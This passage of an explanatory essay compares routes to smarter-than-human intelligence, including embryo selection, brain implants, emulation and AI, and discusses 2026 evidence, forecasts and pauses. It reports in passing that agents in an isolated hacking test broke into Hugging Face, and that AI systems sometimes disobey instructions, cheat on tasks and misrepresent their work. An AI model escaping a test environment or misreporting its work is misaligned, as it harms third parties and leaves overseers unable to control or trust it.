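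| Embryos to choose from | Gain at *v* = 5% | Gain at *v* = 10% | Gain at *v* = 50%, as Shulman and Bostrom assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 points | 1.9 points | 4.2 points |
| 5 | 2.8 | 3.9 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 5.2 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.9 | 8.4 | 18.8 |

With today's published predictors, choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 4 or 5 points. In 2019, Ehud Karavani and colleagues put the realistic gain at only about 2.5. Companies have promised more. The *Guardian* reported in 2024 that the American firm Heliospect was offering more than 6 points from the best of ten, which by this formula would need a predictor with a *v* of about 14%. All these figures assume that every embryo could become a healthy baby, but many can't, and a round of IVF often produces fewer than ten embryos.

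Small gains in average IQ could still matter a great deal for science, because they would greatly increase the number of people with very high scores. If the average rose by 3.6 points and the spread stayed the same, about twice as many people would score above 145. If it rose by 11.5 points, more than nine times as many would.

But the feedback would be extremely slow. A child born from a selected embryo needs at least twenty years to grow up and learn enough to improve the genetics. At 25 years per generation, a century allows four rounds. No plausible gain per round would make this an intelligence explosion, although a more capable generation might invent a faster method.

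Simple embryo selection requires few advances in other technology. IVF, DNA testing and databases of test scores already exist, so people could continue it even if everything else stalled. A stall would hurt it less than any other route, but it also has the slowest feedback.

### Repeated selection and editing

Shulman and Bostrom also considered a way to fit many generations of selection into a few years. A laboratory would take stem cells from the best embryos, turn them into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again. No child would be born until after the last round. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing one embryo in ten each time would raise IQ by up to 65 points after five rounds and up to 130 after ten rounds.

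Those figures are upper limits. Each round uses up some of the genetic variation that the next one needs. The predictor would also become less reliable, because it was trained on data from ordinary people and would be applied to combinations of genes that nobody has ever had. Someone with every known variant for higher test scores might be brilliant or might be ill.

The necessary biology isn't ready either. Researchers have grown mouse stem cells into eggs that produced healthy pups, but doing the same with human cells has proved much harder. If the method did work, each laboratory round might take months. It would still take decades for the improved minds to contribute to further research, because the embryos would first have to grow into adults.

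Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly instead of relying on chance to produce good combinations, but a large gain would require many edits. If each variant added a fifth of an IQ point, a gain of 20 points would require 100 correct edits in one embryo. Editors would also have to know which variants cause the effect, and most of those that studies find are only located near the true cause and tend to be inherited with it. Current methods also sometimes cut DNA in the wrong place.

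Laws would slow all of this further. Britain doesn't let clinics select embryos for intelligence, while the United States has no federal law against it. Many countries ban using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited, trying to disable one gene to protect them from HIV. A court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

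People object that a child can't consent, that the rich would benefit first, and that governments have used ideas about heredity to justify terrible abuses. A practical objection matters more for the speed of feedback, because finding out whether a heavily selected or edited person is healthy at forty takes forty years. If a regulator required that wait before allowing the next step, each round would take much longer than a generation.

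### Implants and drugs

A device connected to the brain would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Existing devices mostly restore abilities lost to illness or injury. MIRI's examples are implants that give deaf people hearing and blind people partial sight, and an artificial hand that its user moves by thought.

Engineers rate computer input devices in bits per second, a measure that combines speed and accuracy. Picking the right square out of 32, for example, conveys 5 bits. Neuralink reported in 2024 that its first implant recipient, who is paralysed, had reached 8 bits per second moving a cursor by thought. The company's engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. The implant helped him greatly, but it only brought him close to what most people can already do with their hands.

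A faster connection wouldn't necessarily help a healthy person think. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister have estimated that human thought and behaviour run at only about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in around a billion. If that is roughly right, the connection isn't what limits people. Bostrom similarly argued in his 2014 book that the eye already sends the brain nearly ten million bits per second, and that the hard part is making sense of them. An implant that also provided that understanding would have to do much of the thinking itself. It would then be an AI connected to a person, and most of the progress would come from AI research.

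Work on memory comes closest to an exception. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues recorded the patterns of brain activity that accompanied successful remembering in a small group of epilepsy patients. When they played similar patterns back through electrodes, the patients did about 35% better on memory tests. This suggests that some parts of thinking could respond directly to stimulation. But remembering more isn't the same as reasoning better, and nobody has shown that the technique would help people who already have good memories.

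Each round of improvement to brain implants takes years, because engineers have to design the new version, surgeons have to implant it, and doctors have to watch for infection and scarring. Software updates are quicker, but they can't add electrodes. Enhancing minds this way also requires advances in materials, chips and surgery, so a general stall in technology would stop progress early.

Drugs are cheaper to try but have done less. A 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues found that in healthy adults, methylphenidate improved test performance by about 0.21 standard deviations and modafinil by 0.12. On a scale like IQ's, these gains would be about 3 and 2 points, and they wear off with the drug. In 2023, Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues found that people who took such drugs worked harder on a difficult puzzle but made worse choices.

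MIRI mentions mice that remembered better after researchers increased the activity of one gene. A similar change may work in people, but simple changes of this kind have had a long time to evolve. Those that didn't evolve probably have drawbacks, such as a greater need for food or a higher risk of seizures. Some of these drawbacks might not matter to people with plenty of food and good hospitals. Even so, a drug that made chemists 2% better at chemistry would hardly speed up the search for a better drug.

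### Networks and organisations

People can also become more intelligent as a group. Bostrom listed several ways to raise collective intelligence, including better communication, education, scientific institutions and prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Such methods have often let groups do what no individual could do alone, such as design a modern aircraft or run a hospital.

He thought they would keep improving humanity's ability to solve problems and might speed up progress on the other routes, but were unlikely to meet his high standard for collective superintelligence by themselves. The internet might reach that standard if engineers spent many years adding better software to it, but the gain would then come from the software.

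A 1999 chess game illustrates both the benefit and the limit of combining many minds. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played against more than 50,000 people who discussed each move online and chose it by vote. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but Kasparov still won, after 62 moves. Adding more players of ordinary strength probably wouldn't have changed the result, because someone still had to see the right move and persuade the others.

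Averaging forecasts gives a similar result. Suppose forecasters all have errors of the same typical size, and the errors of any two have a correlation of 0.2 because they read the same news. The typical error of the average of *n* forecasts is then √(0.2 + 0.8/*n*) times that of a single forecast. Averaging ten forecasts cuts the error to 53%, and averaging a thousand cuts it to 45%, which is about the lowest a group of any size can reach. To do better, the group needs people who think differently or have other information, which depends partly on organisation and partly on luck.

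Coordination gets harder as groups grow. Ten people can form 45 pairs, while 100 people can form 4,950, so large groups divide into departments and then have trouble moving knowledge between them. Better tools make coordination easier, and better-organised engineers build better tools, which creates the feedback loop Engelbart set out to exploit. This loop can also work with very little new technology, since a firm can change how it holds meetings or pays its staff even during a stall. But reorganising a laboratory takes months, and finding out whether the change helped usually takes years.

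### When the easy gains run out

Hanson doubts that human intelligence can keep rising at a good pace, because people will use the easy methods first and each further gain will be harder. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, for example, selecting the best of ten embryos gains 11.5 IQ points, and selecting the best of a thousand gains 24.3, only about twice as much.

Enhancement could still continue despite his doubt. More intelligent people might discover an entirely new method, and, as with AI, extra minds can make up for problems getting harder if they arrive soon enough. But they will nearly always arrive too late if the method depends on raising children.

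This objection applies less to emulations. They don't need childhoods, they could run on as many chips as anyone was willing to buy, and an improvement to one could spread to all the others in the time it takes to copy a file.

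## The case for and against AI as the most probable route

An old reason for expecting smarter-than-human intelligence is that there are several possible routes to it. *What is the Singularity?* describes "several independent technologies" heading towards it, and Vinge thought this variety made it more likely. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of getting there, brain emulation 20% and the enhancement of living people 10%. If these chances are independent, all three routes fail with probability 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 50%, compared with 30% for AI alone.

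Statistical independence is a strong assumption. It means that the failure of one route would leave the chances of the others unchanged, but some obstacles would affect several routes at once. AI, emulation and brain-computer links all need plenty of computing power. A nuclear war could stop every route, as could a stable worldwide dictatorship, which MIRI also lists as a possible obstacle. The Singularity Institute may have meant only that different people are working on each technology with different tools.

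Suppose all three routes need the world to stay peaceful and rich enough to pay for the research, and the chance of that is 50%. If that condition holds, AI has a 60% chance of succeeding, emulation 40% and enhancement 20%. Their overall chances are still 30%, 20% and 10%, but the chance that at least one succeeds is now 0.5 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.8), or about 40%. If the weaker routes could succeed only where AI also did, they would add nothing and the total would be 30%. The errors in the three estimates can also be linked, since a forecaster who is too hopeful about technology in general will have set them all too high.

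Other obstacles affect only one route. Bostrom (2014), in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, notes that emulation needs very sophisticated equipment but no deep theoretical breakthrough. Emulation could still succeed, then, if AI fails because nobody understands intelligence well enough to program it.

### Getting there and getting there first

The chance that a route ever works is different from the chance that it works first, which also depends on speed. With the invented figures above, and independent routes, the order of arrival makes a considerable difference:

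| Route | Chance that it ever works | Chance that it comes first, if AI is fastest and enhancement slowest | Chance that it comes first, if enhancement is fastest and AI slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 30% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Emulation | 20% | 14% | 18% |
| Enhancement | 10% | 5.6% | 10% |
| None | | 50.4% | 50.4% |

AI is the most likely winner in both cases, but its share of the outcomes in which any route works falls from 60% to 44%. If emulation had a 25% chance of working instead of 20%, it would beat AI in the last column, by 22.5% to about 20%, so a route that is less likely to work can still be the more likely winner if it is quicker.

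AI is the favourite partly because it is a broad category. Bostrom describes three quite different ways to program an AI: borrowing principles from the brain, working from mathematics, and relying on enormous computing power. If each had an independent 15% chance of success, AI would have a 39% chance overall. The route claim is about AI of any kind, so this is no objection to it, but it does mean that evidence against one kind of AI weakens the claim less than it seems to.

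Vinge and the institute were counting routes to smarter-than-human intelligence, but an explosion also requires each improvement to speed up the next. Embryo selection might produce people cleverer than anyone alive and still not lead to an explosion, because each round takes a generation. This requirement removes most of the probability that the biological routes would lead to an explosion, but much less of the probability that emulation would.

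### The advantages of digital minds

Even if human-level minds of every kind existed tomorrow, the digital ones would probably improve fastest, for reasons Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon gave in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). A digital mind can use as much hardware as its owners can buy, while the skull limits the size of a brain. Neurons are so slow that a brain can't quickly do anything that takes more than about a hundred steps in a row, and computers don't have this limit. Copying a digital expert takes minutes, while educating a human one takes decades. The copies can share one set of goals, which human teams rarely do, and programmers can edit a digital mind directly.

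A comment on *Draft of Muehlhauser and Salamon Intelligence Explosion* adds that an AI could trace the causes of its mistakes more easily than people can. People remember their conclusions better than the steps that led to them, so they often can't find out why they made a mistake. An AI that saved occasional snapshots of itself and recorded its inputs could replay any past state exactly. It could also collect puzzles with known answers, change something in a copy of itself, and test the copy on all the puzzles before adopting the change.

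AI developers already work somewhat like this, with saved versions of their models and automatic tests. But they can look at every number inside a language model and still not know why it gave a particular answer. Chan and colleagues also report that recent generations have become harder to oversee. Copying one researcher a million times also has a drawback, because all the copies have the same blind spots.

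Bostrom thinks that the limits of information processing are far higher in machines than in biological brains, even enhanced ones. If he is right, enhanced brains could be at most an early stage. But brain emulations are also digital and have nearly all the advantages that Muehlhauser and Salamon list, so these advantages don't explain why AI should come before emulation.

A better explanation is that each stage of AI development earns money that can fund the next. An unfinished AI can translate, write programs and help to build the next AI, whereas hardly anyone would buy an unfinished emulation of a person. Chan and colleagues say that leading AI companies are spending more, as a share of US output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined, while brain emulation is still a tiny field. Investors can be wrong, so heavy spending doesn't show that AI will work, but it makes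 AI more likely to come first if it does. AI's short cycle of improvement has the same effect, since it takes months, compared with years for implants and decades for children.

Vinge expected intelligence amplification to be easier than AI because he thought adding to a working human mind should be simpler than finding out what a mind is and then building one. In 1993 he wrote that a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test, but highly educated people have worked with computers ever since without causing an intelligence explosion.

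Vinge also suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. Some organisers did, and for several years good teams could beat the best programs playing alone. Then the programs became so strong that a human partner added little. Chess is much simpler than research, but it shows how amplification can lead at first and then lose to AI, because the computer keeps improving and the person doesn't. A researcher who directs AI agents today is part of a similar team, which moves from amplification towards AI as the researcher does less of the thinking.

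### The evidence up to October 2026

Much of the evidence that AI is the most probable route comes from the companies that build it. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reports that the share of its approved code written by AI rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. OpenAI says it uses AI help in practically every part of the company. Google says it uses AI help, to different degrees, in almost all its work on code, technical design and research ideas.

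Chan and colleagues also cite cases in which AI systems outperformed human experts at solving one AI safety research problem and, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. One automated system came up with ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, though workshops usually have lower standards than the main conference.

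In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the system completed successfully had needed human intervention.

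METR's measure of task length comes from outside these companies. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and said its tasks couldn't reliably measure anything longer. That is at least 270 times the figure for GPT-4, about three years after GPT-4's release. Chan and colleagues report tentative extrapolations in which AI can do months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume the trend continues far beyond the longest task METR can measure.

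These figures measure how much AI can do, but not how much it speeds up research. Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress due to AI. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index are consistent with that finding. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. That is a rise of about 16 points a year, close to the 14 or 15 that Epoch AI reports for the trend since 2024.

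In August 2026, near the end of that period, AI was completing about a quarter of Anthropic's research work with only high-level supervision. This help may be too recent to show in the index, may not be worth much yet, or may only make up for ideas getting harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet self-sustaining but seems to be getting stronger.

This is much better evidence that AI leads the other routes than that an explosion will happen, though it doesn't prove the latter. AI systems already do a measurable share of the work of improving AI, while nobody has emulated a scientist's brain and no enhanced person has sped up work on enhancement.

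### Doubts about AI and doubts about its lead

Some reasons to doubt that AI will succeed are not reasons to expect another route to succeed first. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, as Alliancy reported in September 2026. He has long argued that an intelligent system needs to learn how the physical world behaves, and that predicting text doesn't teach it enough. But the systems he wants to build instead are also AI. If he is right, human-level AI will probably arrive later and by a different method. That would weaken the claim that AI is the most probable route only if the delay gave another route time to catch up.

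In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. The team repeated one of the tests with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome. Two papers are a tiny sample, and laboratories have released stronger models since. Still, the results suggest that AI can carry out experiments more easily than it can produce research that experts accept.

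AI's abilities are also uneven. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. They think AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and hacking long before it does so in general. If it stayed poor at choosing research questions, people would still have to choose them, which would slow research and delay any explosion. The delay would give the other routes more time, but they would still have their own problems to solve.

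Some older objections affect the routes differently. The physicist Roger Penrose argues that human thought involves something no computer can calculate. If so, ordinary AI and ordinary emulation would both fail, and biological enhancement would become the leading route. MIRI replies that the AI need not be a classical computer, because engineers might build a machine that uses whatever physical process the brain uses. The philosopher John Searle argues that running a program is not enough to have a mind. MIRI answers that an explosion requires machines that solve problems, whether or not they are conscious.

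Forecasts that AI will take a long time are a more serious objection to it as the most probable route, because other routes would have more time to succeed first. Many forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all kinds of intellectual work as well as people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) surveyed a panel of experts and a group of forecasters with strong records. Metaculus, a forecasting website, collects predictions from the public. The table compares dates from these two sources with older ones from MIRI's list and Bostrom's article.

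| Who answered | What they were forecasting | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| 26 contributors to reports on emerging technologies, 2005 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2085 |
| People at a conference on AGI, 2009 | Superintelligence, given massive new funding | 2045 |
| People at an Oxford conference, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2050 |
| Leading AI researchers, in a survey Bostrom cited in 2014 | AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2050 |
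| The Forecasting Research Institute's experts, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |
| The same institute's superforecasters, 2026 | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | The first general AI system | 2032 |

The institute's experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100. Combined with their median date of 2050, this implies only about a 40% chance of AGI by that year. But their definition requires AI to be better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an intelligence explosion might only require AI to be good at AI research. The institute also says that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

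The older forecasts are a reason not to rely on any of these dates. The median moved from 2085 to 2050 in six years, partly because different people answered. At another conference, in 2006, 41% of participants said machines would never reach the human level.

Someone can be confident that AI will eventually produce an intelligence explosion and still be unsure that it will do so before any other route, because that depends partly on when AGI arrives. If it arrives around 2032, the other routes have little time. If it arrives in 2050, a child born today will be 24, old enough to start a career in research. Emulation might be close too, since the Allen Institute thinks a simulation of the human brain is probably a few decades away.

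### Pauses and regulation

The other routes are probably decades behind AI, so a pause in AI would have to last that long for one of them to overtake it. The pauses of 2026 were far shorter. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking an isolated test of hacking ability broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI later stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models and would resume when it was confident in additional safeguards.

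Chan and colleagues want governments to consider stronger measures, including safety requirements for continued development, limits on how much capabilities can rise in a given period, and ways to stop particular research jobs in data centres. They also want better methods for verifying international agreements. They aim to make an intelligence explosion safer, and don't propose holding AI back until another route has succeeded.

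Vinge thought that bans would fail even if every government feared the result, because better automation gives such an economic and military advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got it first. Gene editing is a partial counterexample, since many countries ban pregnancies with edited embryos and very few people have tried to start one. But an edited baby offers no quick advantage to an army or a company, whereas a better AI might. For now, laws restrict some biological routes to greater intelligence more than they restrict AI.

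A government could also slow AI without banning it. Cunningham and colleagues point out that regulation or slow adoption might keep people doing research that AI could do equally well at the same cost. But a law that reserved a tenth of the work for people could still allow a tenfold speed-up, so it would have to reserve much more to prevent an explosion.

The kind of restriction matters as much as its length. A limit on data centres would hurt emulation too, since human emulations would need enormous numbers of chips, but a ban on training large AI models would not affect emulation. If chips kept improving during such a ban, however, AI developers would have more computing power when it ended than when it began, and might soon regain their lead.

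### Enhancing people first

*Enhancing Human Minds for the Alignment Problem* argues for raising human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence. It is a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page describes alignment, which means making an AI's goals match what people intend, as probably solvable but far too hard for today's researchers to get right on the first critical try. It suggests that people "one or two steps beyond Einstein" might manage it.

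The proposal assumes that people are safer than machines. People share basic motives, usually understand one another's reasoning, and can partly judge who is kind. More intelligent people might also write better treaties and laws. If they advanced science and medicine quickly, there would be less reason to hurry towards superhuman AI.

Bostrom expects the enhancement of human intelligence to bring superintelligent machines sooner, because cleverer people would make faster progress in computer science. But he thinks it would be better on balance if more competent people were in charge when the machines arrived. MIRI similarly says that brain-computer links might hasten an intelligence explosion by helping people solve the hard problems of AI.

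The Berkeley Genomics Project promotes reprogenetics, the use of genetic technology to influence the traits of future children. *A basic case for donating to the Berkeley Genomics Project* calls this the most feasible way to amplify human intelligence and one of the top few priorities for reducing the risk from AI. According to the project's funding page on Manifund, the only hope is to delay AGI at least until people can solve alignment. In *Unnatural Selection*, Vesoulis (2026) describes technologists and prominent Silicon Valley figures who fund embryo companies because of fears about AI. These companies work mainly on preventing disease, but also on traits such as intelligence.

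An obvious objection to enhancing people first is that it would take too long. *FAQ: Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help?*, by a supporter of reprogenetics, calls it a very common objection that AGI will probably arrive within a decade or two. If the first strongly enhanced children were born in 2028, which is very optimistic, and began doing research at 25, they would start in 2053. If AGI would otherwise arrive in 2032, it would have to be delayed by 21 years. If it would otherwise arrive in 2050, a delay of three years would be enough. The case for enhancing people first is therefore much stronger if AGI is decades away or a long pause is achievable.

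Enhancing adults would avoid the wait. The book's website lists an analysis arguing that gene editing might significantly raise an adult's intelligence. Nobody has shown that this works. The editing tools would have to reach very many brain cells without harming them, and some of the relevant genes may act mainly before birth or in childhood.

Safety also conflicts with speed. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, expects problems of trust and coordination to be manageable if the people being enhanced are visibly altruistic from the start and become smarter only slowly. Slow enhancement would require an even longer pause. And if enhancement also sped up AI research, as Bostrom expects, it could shorten the time left for alignment. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025) asks whether amplifying human intelligence would raise or lower the risk from AGI. The writer, who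 works on amplification, expects it to lower the risk but asks for counterarguments.

The proposal is compatible with the claim that AI is the most probable route. According to the same website, the enhanced researchers would only need to be intelligent enough to work out how to build an aligned superintelligence, not become superintelligences themselves. The first minds beyond the present human range would then be biological, but AI could still be the route to the intelligence explosion.

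### AI as a help to other routes

AI could also bring the other routes closer. It has already reduced the cost of tracing neurons in brain scans, and it might improve the prediction of traits from genes. For emulation to overtake AI with this help, however, AI would have to be good enough to transform neuroscience but not AI research.

Neuroscience or genetics seems unlikely to set off an intelligence explosion before AI does. Chan and colleagues think companies may well automate AI research before most other work, partly because it has many clear measures of success and gives them an advantage over competitors. Neuroscience would be slower, because on the 2026 memo's estimate even a superintelligence would need at least six months to produce the first human copy, and AI would already have come first by then. Genetics would take much longer, because even with better predictions, children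 would still need years to grow up.

Progress on emulation would also help AI. Bostrom expects that before anyone completes an emulation, the research will probably contribute to AI that borrows from the brain without fully copying it. For example, if neuroscientists discovered how synapses store a memory after a single experience, AI developers might use the principle within months, before anyone had scanned a whole brain.

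Emulation would have its best chance under a long ban on general AI that still allowed narrow scientific software. Such software could keep making brain maps cheaper and models of neurons more accurate while work on more capable AI was halted. Governments would have to enforce the ban for decades and stop AI developers from using what neuroscientists had learned.
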